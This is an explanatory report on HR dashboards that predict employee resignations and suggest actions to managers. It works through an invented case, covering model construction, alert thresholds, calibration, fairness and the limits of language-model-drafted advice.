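# HR dashboards that recommend actions to managers, and who takes the final decision

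## What these systems do and who is involved

An HR dashboard shows an employer figures about its workforce, such as headcount, staff turnover and pay. Older dashboards only report these figures, and the personnel department draws any conclusions. Many current products also flag an employee or a team, propose a step, and send the proposal to someone who can take it. The practice belongs to people analytics, the use of personnel data and statistics to inform decisions about employees. When software proposes a step, the employer has to settle who may accept or refuse it. This could be the line manager, who directs the employee's daily work and answers for the team's results, or an HR professional, who works in the personnel department and advises managers or decides on personnel matters. The employer could also let the software act on its proposals without human approval.

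In February 2023 SHRM, the US association of HR professionals, published Dave Zielinski's article *How People Analytics Shape Key Decisions*, which describes dashboards that track headcount, voluntary turnover and the time since an employee's last promotion or pay rise. Stacia Garr of the research firm RedThread told Zielinski that suppliers were only beginning to recognise line managers as full users of their systems. By September 2026 the trade press was reporting a broad push by suppliers to put AI advice inside the systems that managers use every day (Lagonsin, 2026, *HiBob launches Galileo-powered workforce intelligence*). HiBob is an HR software company, and the first AI agents in its product deal with job structures, pay and performance management.

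### The case of Ana

The rest of this report uses one invented example. Ana is an engineer at a company with a few thousand employees. The company's HR software uses personnel records to give each employee a risk score, which is the estimated probability that they will resign within the next year. Ana's score crosses a limit that the company has set, and the software sends her line manager an alert with two suggested actions: discuss Ana's career with her, and request a pay review.

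Her manager can have the conversation without asking anyone, but can only request the pay review, which HR or whoever holds the budget will grant or refuse. In economic terms, the manager holds the decision right (the recognised authority to choose among the options and see the choice through) over the conversation but not over the pay. Even where the manager holds that official right, it may mean little in practice if the manager accepts whatever the software proposes.

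### What each party knows and wants

The software supplier knows how its model works and what kinds of records go into it, but knows nothing about Ana beyond those records. It earns money when the employer renews the contract, so it has reason to want alerts that managers open and act on, which are not necessarily the correct ones.

Ana's employer has its own analytics team, which chooses the records the dashboard uses and sets the threshold for an alert. The team can check how many past alerts came before a resignation, and it knows where the data are sparse. Its members have probably never met Ana. They want lower turnover across the company, so one mistaken alert matters little to them if enough of the others are right.

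The HR professional can see what other engineers in Ana's grade earn, what the budget allows, and what the company did in similar cases last year. If Ana gets a rise and her colleagues hear about it, they will bring their own requests to HR. So HR wants the company to treat similar cases alike and to make a decision HR can defend if somebody complains.

Ana's manager knows things that no database holds, such as that she has been restless since a project closed, or that she has just bought a flat nearby. Some of her work may also be missing from the data. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, argues that algorithmic evaluation misses mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions because they are hard to measure. The paper is conceptual and offers no measurements. For example, if Ana trains the new engineers, her manager probably knows it and the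 software probably has no record of it. But the manager also has a stake in the decision. Losing Ana would hurt the team's results, a rise from a central budget costs the manager nothing, and the manager may be the reason she wants to leave.

Only Ana knows whether she is thinking of leaving. She wants good work and fair pay, and she may object to an employer scoring how likely she is to stay. She may not know the score exists, in which case she will think the conversation about her career was her manager's own idea.

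### Four kinds of output

This software can report, predict, suggest an action, or carry one out itself. A report describes the past, such as eleven engineers resigning last year or Ana last having a rise 26 months ago. A prediction gives the probability of a future event, such as Ana's resignation. A suggested action is a step for a human to take. When the software carries out the action itself, it books a meeting in Ana's and her manager's calendars or files a request for a pay review, and the manager learns of it afterwards.

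A real tool close to Ana's case predicts resignations but leaves the people who receive its warnings to decide what to do. Researchers at the University of Reading built it with the Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust, an English hospital trust with about 7,500 staff. According to the University of Reading's *Tool predicting NHS staff resignations scoops top AI prize* (2026), it estimates how likely staff are to resign, warns managers early, and shows HR teams which factors drive an individual's risk. Before that, managers often learned of a problem only after the person had decided to leave. This is the developers' own account, published when the tool won an award, and it includes no figure for resignations avoided.

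SAP, the German business software company, sells the *People Intelligence Assistant*, which suggests actions as well as reporting figures. According to SAP, it continuously monitors measures of headcount, attrition, recruitment, skills and cost, and highlights those that pass a set threshold. One of its three AI agents monitors these figures, another looks for correlations and explains them in ordinary language, and a "Recommendations Agent" then proposes steps suited to the user's role, for example to reduce "regrettable attrition", the departure of people whom the employer wanted to keep. SAP promises "root-cause analysis", but the method it names is correlation analysis, and a correlation between low pay and resignations does not establish that pay caused them. The monitoring SAP describes covers segments of the workforce, such as engineering, rather than individual employees.

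Even if a dashboard correctly predicts that Ana will resign, that is no evidence that the pay review it suggests would keep her. Garr gave SHRM the example of employers that paid new staff large bonuses for staying a year or longer. They spent millions, then found in their own data that the bonuses had no meaningful effect on retention.

There is no firm line between suggesting an action and taking it. Suppose a dashboard alerts a manager that an employee, Ana, might leave, and suggests a pay review. The request is already filled in and goes to HR automatically unless the manager objects within five days. The manager still formally decides, but an override, a human decision that departs from the software's suggestion, now takes effort, while agreeing takes none. Sending the alert is also an action the software takes on its own. Nobody at the company chose to tell the manager that Ana might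 leave, and the manager cannot forget it.

### From a reminder to a dismissal

Employers can use dashboard recommendations for almost any personnel decision. These decisions differ in how much someone could lose from a mistake and how far they can be reversed.

| Decision | Cost of a mistake | Can the employer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to hold a meeting | Half an hour for two people | Nothing to undo |
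| Conversation about a career | Awkwardness; Ana may suspect monitoring | No, but the harm is usually small |
| Pay rise | A cost every year, and similar claims from colleagues | With difficulty, since few employees accept a cut |
| Transfer | Lost expertise, a disrupted team | Yes, while the old post is open |
| Promotion | The wrong person in the post, a better candidate passed over | Rarely without humiliation |
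| Formal warning | A mark on the employee's file | On paper; the manager will remember it |
| Dismissal | Loss of income and standing | Seldom in practice |

More harmful decisions are not always harder to reverse. A mistaken pay rise does Ana no harm, but the employer will find it hard to take back. A refusal is easy to reverse in principle, but often nobody notices that there is a decision to reverse. This matters for Ana because the same risk score can lead managers to opposite decisions. One manager who reads "likely to resign" asks for a pay review, while another gives a place on a training course to someone expected to stay. Ana then misses out on the training, even though the second manager followed no suggestion and issued no document.

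A dismissal needs human review, in the sense of an examination by a person with the information, time and authority to change the result, but a reminder to hold a meeting doesn't. The employer's legal duties grow heavier towards the bottom of the table. Pay and promotion decisions are contentious even without software. Workplace Journal's *Over 75% of managers face pay decision appeals due to data gaps* (2026) reports HiBob's finding that 76% of managers had faced a formal appeal against a promotion decision within a year, and 78% against a decision on base pay. HRreview's *Pay decisions under strain as managers admit fairness doubts* (2026) adds that the survey firm Censuswide questioned 4,700 managers in several regions around the turn of the year. HiBob sells software meant to solve the problem, and the percentages seem very high for formal appeals. They support the claim that employees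 contest such decisions, but are weak evidence of how often.

### How common the tools are

The best figures on adoption come from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. They cover algorithmic management, the use of software to automate all or part of a task that human managers used to do, which is broader than Ana's case. In *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) report on 2024 telephone interviews with 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees in six countries. They stratified the sample by firm size and sector and weighted the answers. The questions covered 15 uses of software for instruction, such as allocating work schedules; monitoring, such as tracking work time or location; and evaluation, such as rewarding good performance or sanctioning poor performance.

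In the survey summarised in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of managers in the United States said that their firm had at least one such tool. The share was 81% in France, 78% in Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which counts a firm as an adopter even if its only tool draws up shift rotas. Tools that evaluate workers are closer to the subject of this report. For these, the European average is 35% and the Japanese figure 11%, while the United States remains at about 90%. Across all six countries, 23% of firms had a tool for rewarding good work and 14% had one for sanctioning poor work. The 15 uses covered do not include predicting resignations or suggesting actions to managers, so the survey does not show how many employers have software like that of Ana's company.

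The OECD survey of managers offers evidence on how they experience such tools. Six in ten said that the tools improved their decisions, partly because they had more information and more autonomy. The most common concern among users, cited by 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong, and 27% could not follow the software's logic. In response to the same survey, the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) called existing protections inadequate in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025). For *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues (2025) surveyed workers in all 27 EU member states, which provides a useful check on managers' answers. This check is limited for resignation scores, since employees cannot report a score that nobody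 has told them about.

The results of newer surveys on AI in HR depend heavily on who was asked and what they were asked. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM surveyed US HR professionals in December 2025 (1,908 according to the text, 1,722 according to the methods note) and did not weight the answers. Of these, 39% had AI in their HR function, rising to 60% at organisations with 5,000 or more employees. Only 27% used it in recruiting, the most common area. The law firm Littler (2026) surveyed more than 300 US executives, in-house lawyers and HR professionals, and HR Dive (2026) gives the share using AI in HR as 54%. MyPerfectResume, a company that sells help with writing CVs, surveyed an online panel of 1,000 US HR employees for *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), and its headline figure is 73% using AI in hiring decisions. The gap between 27% and 73% is too wide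 for a few months of growth to explain.

General figures on AI are no substitute either. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI, but that figure includes use for any purpose, such as drafting advertisements with a chatbot.

The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026) covers HiBob's latest research, which is closer to the subject. It reports that AI now informs performance ratings (64%), promotions (51%), pay rises (50%) and redundancies (42%), and that 73% have used information from AI to challenge a manager's proposed decision. These figures also come from a seller, and several concern only HR professionals who already use AI to review such decisions, so they are a poor guide to employers in general. In these challenges, the software's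 output strengthens HR's position against the line manager, whereas in Ana's case it goes to the manager first.

By contrast, SHRM's respondents placed talent management and employee relations among the areas where HR uses AI least, and a conversation meant to keep Ana from leaving would fall between those two. Most employers probably still don't use software that flags individuals and suggests what to do about them. It is likely more common at large employers, and it probably spreads mainly because suppliers add it to systems their customers already have.

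## How personnel data become a risk score and an alert

Before an alert about Ana reaches her manager, several people have decided what counts as leaving, which records to use, how to turn those records into a probability, and how high the probability must be before the software sends an alert. The manager never sees these choices, and changing any one of them could have prevented the alert.

### Defining the event and assembling the records

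The predicted event should be one the employer can hope to prevent. *Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design* (2017) divides turnover into departures that the company causes, resignations, and retirements. A conversation about careers mainly helps prevent resignations. The analysts also have to choose the period the score covers. Ana's company uses a year, while HR Signal, a retention product described in HR Brew's *Employee turnover is expensive*, uses 90 days. If the risk is constant over time, a 20% chance of resigning within a year is about a 5% chance within three months, so nobody can compare scores from two products without knowing their periods.

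HR data usually form a table with one row per employee and one column per attribute, such as job title or salary (*Integrating SAINT with Tree-Based Models*, 2026). Other typical columns are length of service, time since the last promotion, changes of manager and sometimes survey answers. Speer, Dutta and colleagues (2019) wrote *Here to stay or go?* to explain how to apply academic research on turnover to employers' messier data, because no single document had done so.

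HR records at Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company, show how messy personnel data can be. Šmite, Zieris and Damm (2025), in *A Wave of Resignations in the Aftermath of Remote Onboarding*, studied resignations there using monthly records from 2016 to 2025, spread across 231 spreadsheets from two successive HR systems. Some employees disappeared from the headcount for months and then reappeared. Others had several start dates, sometimes because someone had swapped the day and month. For 9% of the employment periods that ended, there was no record of the departure, so the researchers could not tell whether the person had resigned. Almost every model of this kind uses length of service, which will be wrong if the start date is wrong.

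### From records to a probability

Logistic regression is often the first model that analysts try. In a client project described by IBM (2019), the data scientists started with it because the client wanted to see how each input affected the result. The model adds up a weighted total of an employee's attributes and converts it into a probability. Suppose Ana's company had fitted this formula to its past resignations (the numbers are invented):

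total = −2.9 + 0.05 × (months since last rise) + 0.6 (if pay is below the median for the grade) − 0.1 × (years of service)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Ana had her last rise 26 months ago, earns less than the median for her grade, and has four years of service. Her total is −2.9 + 1.3 + 0.6 − 0.4 = −1.4, which gives a 20% probability of resigning. The weights are the values that make the company's actual pattern of resignations most likely. If Ana had had a rise yesterday, the formula would give about 6%, because past employees with a recent rise left less often, but this does not show that a rise would keep her at the company.

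A decision tree instead sorts employees into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have less than two years of service or are paid below the median. Each employee's score is the past leaving rate of their group. A random forest averages the results of many such trees. Vanstraelen (2016), in *Innovative HR Analytics to Drive Business Results with Higher Impact*, describes IBM's system as using decision trees with monthly data updates.

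These models usually predict whether someone will resign within a fixed period. This makes poor use of data on people who joined recently or left for another reason, because nobody knows whether they would have resigned within that period. A survival model instead uses how long each person stayed. Someone still employed after three years counts as having stayed at least three years, and so does someone laid off at that point. Statisticians call such records censored. Suppose 10 of 100 new engineers resign in their first year, and the company lays off another 5 at the end of that year. Of the remaining 85, 17 resign in the second year, which is 20%. The Kaplan-Meier method multiplies the shares who stayed each year, 0.9 × 0.8, to estimate that 72% would stay two years if there were no layoffs.

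A Cox model compares the resignation rates of two groups at the same length of service, and the result is a hazard ratio. Šmite and colleagues found that people who joined Ericsson during the remote-work period resigned at 0.56 times the rate of earlier hires in their first six months, but at 1.8 times the rate over the next two and a half years. After three years there was no significant difference. A model with a single weight for "hired remotely" would have combined these three results into one number.

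Ignoring time can also make a model look better than it is. *WELD* (2025) tested whether workers' facial expressions over their first 30 active days predicted who would leave. Given one leaver and one stayer, the best yes-or-no model gave the leaver the higher score 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A survival model, which ranks people by how soon they leave, reached 52%. Apparently the 79% result mostly reflected who had been there long enough to be in the data. Both figures are rough because the test included only 27 people, but the same mistake could happen with ordinary HR records.

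### Testing on a later period

A model usually does better on the data used to fit it than on new data, so analysts have to test it on cases they held back. Holding back a random fifth of employees makes the test too easy. If a site closed in March and many people left, the model learns about the closure from the leavers in the training data and uses it to identify the leavers who were held back. *Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets* (2025), on turnover in Hong Kong's financial sector, therefore always tests on a later period than the training period. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) keeps the prediction periods for training and testing from overlapping.

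Test data are most reliable when they are collected before anyone acts on the scores. If a manager persuades an employee to stay, a correct prediction that the employee would leave looks wrong. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) has such data from three firms. Before they began using the screening tool, the firms recorded which new hires were still employed after 90 days.

If the dashboard displays a percentage, analysts also have to check that it is accurate. They take everyone who scored about 20%, wait a year and count the resignations. If about 20 in 100 resigned, the score is calibrated at that level. They repeat the check at the other levels. HR Signal's score runs from 1 to 99 and looks like a percentage, but HR Brew reports only that a higher number means a greater likelihood of leaving, so a manager who reads 80 as an 80% chance could be badly wrong.

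Because few employees leave, analysts often duplicate leavers' records, or remove some of the stayers', until the two groups are the same size. This spoils calibration, because the model then gives probabilities for a company where half the staff leave. If the true rate is 10%, a score of 50% means a 10% chance of leaving, and the analysts have to convert the scores before anyone sees them.

### Setting the limit

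Suppose Ana's company has 1,000 employees, of whom 120 will resign within the year, and sends an alert for every risk score above 15%. At that threshold, the model flags 60% of the employees who will resign and 15% of those who will stay. This produces 72 correct alerts (60% of 120) and 132 false ones (15% of 880), so about 35% of the 204 alerts are correct.

The table shows what happens if the company raises the limit to 30%, assuming the model then catches 40% of leavers and wrongly flags 5% of stayers. In the last row, the limit is back at 15% and the error rates are the original ones, but only 60 people leave.

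| Case | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Leavers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at 15%, 120 leave | 72 | 132 | 35% | 48 |
| Limit at 30%, 120 leave | 48 | 44 | 52% | 72 |
| Limit at 15%, 60 leave | 36 | 141 | 20% | 24 |

The model's precision is the share of its alerts that are right, and its recall is the share of leavers it flags. A higher limit improves precision but lowers recall. Ana's risk score of 20% triggers an alert only at the lower limit. She is one of 112 employees whose scores fall between the two limits, and 24 of them will resign.

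When the leaving rate halves, four alerts in five are false, because the model has fewer leavers to find and more stayers to flag by mistake. It is no worse at telling the two groups apart. Whether this many false alerts is acceptable depends on what follows an alert, since 141 unnecessary conversations cost far less than the same number of unnecessary pay rises.

### How well HR records predict resignations

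The 35% in the example is generous compared with the result of the best-documented test. Crunchr's *Predicting Employee Turnover* cites two Dutch studies for its claim that core HR data alone cannot produce reliable predictions for individuals. Crunchr sells people analytics software and was involved in both studies.

In a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Predicting voluntary employee turnover using core employee data*, van Bekhoven (2017) used Crunchr's monthly records of a company with about 5,300 employees. He trained a logistic regression on one half-year and tested it on the next, in which 9.5% of staff resigned. Precision averaged about 17% over all levels of recall, against 9.5% for flagging everybody. It was about 26% at the point where the model had caught a tenth of the leavers. In round numbers, an employer would get a list of 200 people, of whom 50 would leave. Finding 50 leavers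 by random selection would take about 526 people. Even these figures probably overstate the model's performance a little, because they come from the best of 20 sets of attributes, compared on the same test data.

Van Bekhoven considered an average precision of 17% hardly usable in practice. Twelve techniques for dealing with rare events brought no significant improvement, and more data of the same kind would probably bring only a moderate one. The most likely explanation is that employees who leave have similar data to those who stay. When Van Bekhoven matched each employee who left with the most similar employee in the data, that employee had also left in only 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the attributes used.

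But the final data covered gender, age, start date, job title, manager, unit, function and location, with no pay, performance ratings or survey answers. The thesis therefore shows that these records were not enough at one company, which is less than Crunchr concludes from it. Ana's employer has pay data, so it might do better. Surveys could help more. A meta-analysis by Rubenstein and colleagues identified 17 predictors of resignation. By Crunchr's count, core HR systems typically hold only two of them, and the strongest, such as job satisfaction and the intention to quit, come from surveys. But many employers promise that survey answers are anonymous, so they cannot use them to score Ana.

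The other study, with the University of Amsterdam, forecast turnover rates for groups defined by location, function or length of service. Crunchr reports that the results were more stable and more useful, but gives no error figures, so this is weak evidence.

*Predicting voluntary turnover through human resources database analysis* reaches a more favorable conclusion about predictions for individuals. Using records from the Belgian branch of a private company, it finds that personnel data alone give valuable predictions. The two findings may not conflict, because the Belgian study measures how well the model ranks leavers above stayers. That measure takes no account of how rare leavers are, so a model can rank people fairly well and still send mostly false alerts.

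Studies of employee turnover prediction are difficult to compare. *Predicting Employee Turnover*, a benchmark of the field, tested 14 methods on nine data sets and found that earlier studies used inconsistent methods and experimental set-ups. Some of the published accuracies above 95% come from a data set of fictional employees that IBM released for practice.

### IBM's 95%

The best-known figure in this field also comes from IBM, whose chief executive, Ginni Rometty, told CNBC in 2019 that the company could predict with 95% accuracy which employees were likely to leave in the next six months. According to the NZ Herald, IBM used the tool internally and was selling it to clients. Fisher College of Business' *Is Artificial Intelligence Replacing HR Soon?* notes that IBM did not reveal the algorithms. Vanstraelen's 2016 slides list hundreds of millions of dollars in benefits from targeted pay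 rises but give no measure of accuracy.

Accuracy normally means the share of employees whom the model classifies correctly. In the 1,000-employee example, a model that flags nobody is 88% accurate, since 880 people stay. The model that sends 204 alerts and finds 72 leavers is only 82% accurate. At a company where 5% of staff resign within six months, a model that flags nobody is 95% accurate.

Rometty may have meant something more impressive, such as that 95% of the people flagged went on to resign. That would make the model extraordinary, but it would also mean that managers' efforts to keep those people almost always failed, and IBM was selling the tool on the promise that such efforts worked. She could also have meant that the model correctly identified 95% of leavers and 95% of stayers. If 5% of 10,000 employees left, it would still produce 475 false alerts alongside 475 correct ones.

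It is also unclear which employees the figure covers. Diane Gherson, IBM's head of HR, told the NZ Herald that the retention programme did not cover the whole company and left out low performers. Brian Kropp of the advisory firm Gartner, which had IBM as a client, said in the same article that the effectiveness of such systems was still somewhat unknown. Without a definition, a test period and a leaving rate, a buyer cannot use the 95% figure to estimate how many alerts will be right.

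### Leaks, changing conditions and stand-ins

Some high test scores come from leakage, meaning the training data contain information nobody had at the time of the prediction. A job status of "serving notice" is an obvious example. Less obviously, an HR officer may cancel a leaver's training plan after the resignation, and the model then learns to associate having no plan with resigning. Later corrections also cause leakage. Šmite and colleagues found that Ericsson's HR staff sometimes reversed or re-dated departures, so a cleaned-up record can differ from the data the software would have had at the time. Monthly snapshots like those in the Delft thesis reduce the problem. Public career profiles are riskier because people can edit them afterwards, as *Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets* notes of LinkedIn.

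A sound model can also go out of date. Ericsson's yearly resignation rate was 5.3% in 2017, 1.8% in 2020 and 4.4% in 2022. A model calibrated in 2017 and still used in 2020 would have given probabilities about three times too high on average, even if it ranked employees correctly by risk. The ranking can change too, since records from before 2020 could not have shown that the people hired remotely would later leave at a higher rate.

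Risk scores may also discriminate. HR Signal told HR Brew that employers do not send it gender, age, ethnicity or marital status. But other columns can stand in for these traits. Employees with long service tend to be older, and part-time work and career breaks are more common among women. The NZ Herald mentions that such software might find higher turnover among women of childbearing age. The best set of attributes in the Delft thesis included gender and age themselves, as well as a measure of how far an employee was in the minority in the team, for example as one of two men among ten people.

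To check whether the scores treat groups differently, the employer has to compare errors by group, which requires data on the traits it kept out of the model. How managers use the alert determines which error does harm. People the model misses lose out if an alert leads to a pay review, while people wrongly flagged lose out if managers keep likely leavers off training courses. Even when error rates are equal, alerts can be right more often for one group than for another. Suppose 12% of one group and 6% of another resign, and in both groups the model catches 60% of leavers and wrongly flags 15% of stayers. An alert is then right 35% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second, as in the first and last rows of the table.

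### One person or a whole group

Ana's 20% means that about one in five past employees with records like hers resigned within a year. Some researchers present descriptions of such groups as their result. Veglio, Romanello and Pedersen, for example, used a decision tree to describe the kinds of employees most likely to leave a multinational company.

Forecasts for large groups are more reliable than forecasts for individuals because chance events in individual lives partly cancel out. Crunchr recommends group forecasts and gives the example that 35 to 45 of 250 high-performing salespeople will probably leave next year. Even that range is too narrow. If each of the 250 independently had exactly a 16% chance of leaving, the expected number would be 40, but the actual number would fall outside 35 to 45 in about one year in three. A range that held in 19 years out of 20 would be about 29 to 51,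 and it would have to be wider if one resignation led to others.

HR can use a forecast like this to estimate how many salespeople to recruit without identifying individuals. It is of little use to Ana's manager, because in a team of eight where each person has a 12% chance of resigning, the expected number of leavers is about one, and there is a 36% chance that nobody leaves.

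## How a prediction becomes a suggested action

Ana's manager needs more than her risk score of 20% to decide what to do. Software can turn the score into a suggested action with a fixed rule, with a model that estimates how much an action would change her chance of resigning, or with a language model that drafts advice from her records and the company's policies. Whichever method the company uses, the suggestion is useful only if the action's benefit justifies the money and time it takes.

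### When an action is worth its cost

An action is worth taking when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. For an action meant to prevent a resignation, the benefit is the fall in the probability of resignation compared with doing nothing, multiplied by the loss a resignation would cause. Suppose a resignation costs Ana's company $50,000 in recruitment, training and lost work, and a mentoring programme costs $1,000 per person. Ana's colleague Ben has a 60% risk of resigning, but he mainly wants to live nearer his parents, so mentoring would lower his risk by only 2 percentage points. That is worth $1,000 (2% of $50,000), which only covers the cost of the programme. Ana's risk is 20%, but mentoring would deal with what is bothering her and lower it by 8 points. That is worth $4,000, a net gain of $3,000. A dashboard that ranks people by risk would put Ben above Ana, even though the company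 would gain only from mentoring Ana.

Dividing the cost by the loss gives the smallest effect that pays for the action, which is 2 points for the mentoring and 6 points for a $3,000 pay rise. The company also pays for the rise when the employee would have stayed anyway. In the earlier example of 204 alerts, 72 of them correct, giving everyone on the list a $3,000 rise would cost $612,000 and would have to prevent 13 of the 72 resignations to pay for itself. Having a conversation with each of them, at $100 of working time per conversation, would cost $20,400, less than half the cost of one resignation.

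Companies have tested this reasoning more on customers than on employees. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* describes a model that ranks customers by how much a retention offer changes their behaviour, after subtracting the offer's cost. In two field experiments, campaigns using this model made significantly more money than campaigns using competing models.

An action can also have the opposite of its intended effect. *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations* describes a trial by Eva Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher in which a phone company encouraged customers to switch to cheaper plans. Within three months, 10% of these customers had left, compared with 6% of those the company had not contacted. The offer apparently made some people notice how much they were spending and broke others' habit of staying. According to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers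 Are Best Left Alone*, the trial covered 65,000 customers in South America, and those with falling or very variable usage were the most likely to leave. A conversation about Ana's career could likewise start her thinking about other employers, though leaving a phone company is only loosely comparable to leaving a job.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule links a condition to an action. Ana's company might suggest a pay review for anyone whose score is above 15% and whose last rise was more than 24 months ago. Ana meets both conditions. iQor, which runs customer service centres, describes a simpler rule in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Predict Employee Attrition Risks and Guide Retention Interventions*. The company scores all 40,000 employees every week, and a score of 65% or more automatically starts a procedure built around a "skip-level" meeting, in which the employee talks to their manager's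 manager.

Rules need little data, but someone has to choose the conditions and steps and update them when pay scales or policies change. In return, HR can explain every suggestion and knows that two employees with the same records will get the same one. Rules also give managers steps to follow when they receive a list of names. UNLEASH (2026), an HR trade publication, warns of a "list trap" in which managers receive more and more names with little guidance, respond inconsistently and eventually do nothing. Its remedy includes standard procedures for responding to alerts.

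However, a standard procedure does not guarantee a useful conversation. Qualfon, another customer service company, reports that the share of employees whom supervisors contacted in its pilot ranged from 47% to 87%, and that supervisors often could not see why an employee had a high score. A supervisor who doesn't know the reason can still hold the meeting but has to guess what to talk about.

The more basic weakness is that a rule like iQor's selects people by risk, with no estimate of whether the meeting will change anything. If many of those above 65% are like Ben, managers will spend time on people the company cannot keep and will miss people like Ana.

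Some tools seem to solve this by showing which change would lower a person's score. *Retention Is All You Need* (Mohiuddin, Welke and colleagues, 2023) describes one built for HR departments. The researchers compared eight prediction models, took the best, and used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each of an employee's attributes contributed to the prediction. Their tool then changes the most influential attributes and recalculates the score. They conclude that such adjustments can turn attrition into retention, but they tested only whether the model's prediction changed, not whether employees who were given a rise stayed. Likewise, the drop in Ana's score after a rise doesn't show that a rise would make her more likely to stay, since employers may mostly give rises to people who are already content.

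### Models that estimate the effect

To estimate the effect directly, the company has to compare similar people who did and did not receive the action. In the usual notation, the effect for people with attributes x is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where Y(1) is the outcome with the action, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and E means the average. Nobody ever sees both outcomes for Ana. So suppose the company offers mentoring to a random half of 200 engineers with records like hers. If 20 of the 100 without mentoring resign and only 12 of the 100 with it, the estimated effect is a fall of 8 points.

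This estimate is very uncertain, because with 100 people in each group the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 2. The company would need about 325 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 8 points, and about 9,500 in each to detect Ben's 2-point effect. A company that sends 204 alerts a year would need more than three years to establish the average effect on people like Ana, and much longer to learn how the effect differs between people.

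*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyzes trials covering over 53,000 students at the City University of New York, some of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised the share of students applying on time by 6.4 percentage points, from a base of 37%. The researchers then asked what would have happened if the university could have reminded only half the students.

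They estimated the effects with a causal forest, which resembles the random forest described earlier. Each tree splits the students into groups that differ as much as possible in their response to the reminder, and the forest averages the results of 3,000 trees. Reminding only the half with the highest estimated effects would have achieved about 68% of the gain from reminding everyone. Targeting the half least likely to apply would have achieved less than a third of that gain, which is worse than choosing students at random, probably because a reminder is a weak intervention and mostly helps people who already meant to apply.

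A simpler model did better than the forest, achieving about 75% of the gain. It assumes that a reminder changes the log-odds of applying by the same amount for everyone, so the probability changes most for students near 50% and least for those near 0% or 100%. If mentoring worked that way, it would help Ben, at 60%, about 1.5 times as much as Ana, at 20%. The example of Ana and Ben therefore shows that the employees at highest risk can be poor targets, not that they usually are. A company has to find out which pattern its own employees follow.

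Evidence from other fields is mixed too. Sharma and Wilder's *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) reanalysed five randomised trials, on subjects from job training and class sizes to acupuncture for headaches. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but the benefit varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. Choosing people by estimated benefit worked much better than choosing them by risk when the researchers gave the model part of the outcome data in advance, which made its estimates accurate. The data available in most of the trials were not good enough to produce such accurate estimates.

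Most employers haven't run a trial and have only records of whom managers chose to help. Managers may help the people they most want to keep, which makes the help look more effective than it is if those people were already happy. Or they may help only after someone threatens to leave, which makes the help look useless. Sharma and Wilder found that even fairly biased estimates of an action's effect could beat risk scores, provided the data would have supported accurate estimates without the bias. So a company with detailed records may still learn something from them.

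Rombaut and Guerry (2020), in *The effectiveness of employee retention through an uplift modeling approach*, applied such a model to HR data. "Uplift" is the marketing term for the effect on an individual. They found that pay and recognition reduced turnover on average, while training and flexibility did not, and that the model could describe the employees who would respond most to each. Ana's manager needs this kind of output, but the pay result may be wrong if employees who got more pay differed in other ways from those who did not.

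### Advice drafted by a language model

A language model can suggest an action without any estimate of the action's effect. Typically, the software searches the company's documents for relevant passages, such as the rules on pay reviews, and gives them to the model with Ana's records and an instruction to draft advice. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The company needs up-to-date policies that the software can search, including tables such as pay scales, and people to check the drafts. *Advancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Structured Enterprise and Internal Data* (2025) tested such a system, mostly on HR policies. Human evaluators scored its answers for faithfulness to the documents, completeness and relevance.

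The model may fill a gap in the records with a false statement. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which a model was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The passages covered the company's activities that year but didn't mention fundraising. The model answered that the company had raised nothing, when the right response was that the passages didn't contain the answer. Similarly, if Ana's manager never logs career conversations, a draft might state that nobody has had one with her.

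Personnel advice also has to satisfy several policies at once. A pay review for Ana might involve rules on eligibility, budgets, equal treatment and the confidentiality of colleagues' pay. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, tested how well chatbots handle such combinations. They generated policies for 30 fictional companies and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two policies. Across nine models, 33.1% of the answers either left out something required or included something forbidden. Five of the models also answered single-policy versions of the requests. Their error rates were 2% to 4% on these and 16% to 49% on the combined requests.

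Liu and colleagues chose requests likely to expose mistakes, so a third is not the rate to expect in ordinary use, and newer models may do better. But they also examined 1,000 real cases from working chatbots. Nearly half involved more than one policy, and these were about three times as likely to go wrong as the rest. For most of the models, the hardest requests required the chatbot to check a precondition before helping. A pay review that needs budget approval first is one such request.

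The advice may also depend very little on the person. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine models played an HR manager assessing job candidates. None rejected anyone, and two gave every candidate the same verdict. These were older models and the task was hiring. But a dashboard that recommends "a supportive conversation" for every employee would have the same fault, and its wording would make the advice look personal.

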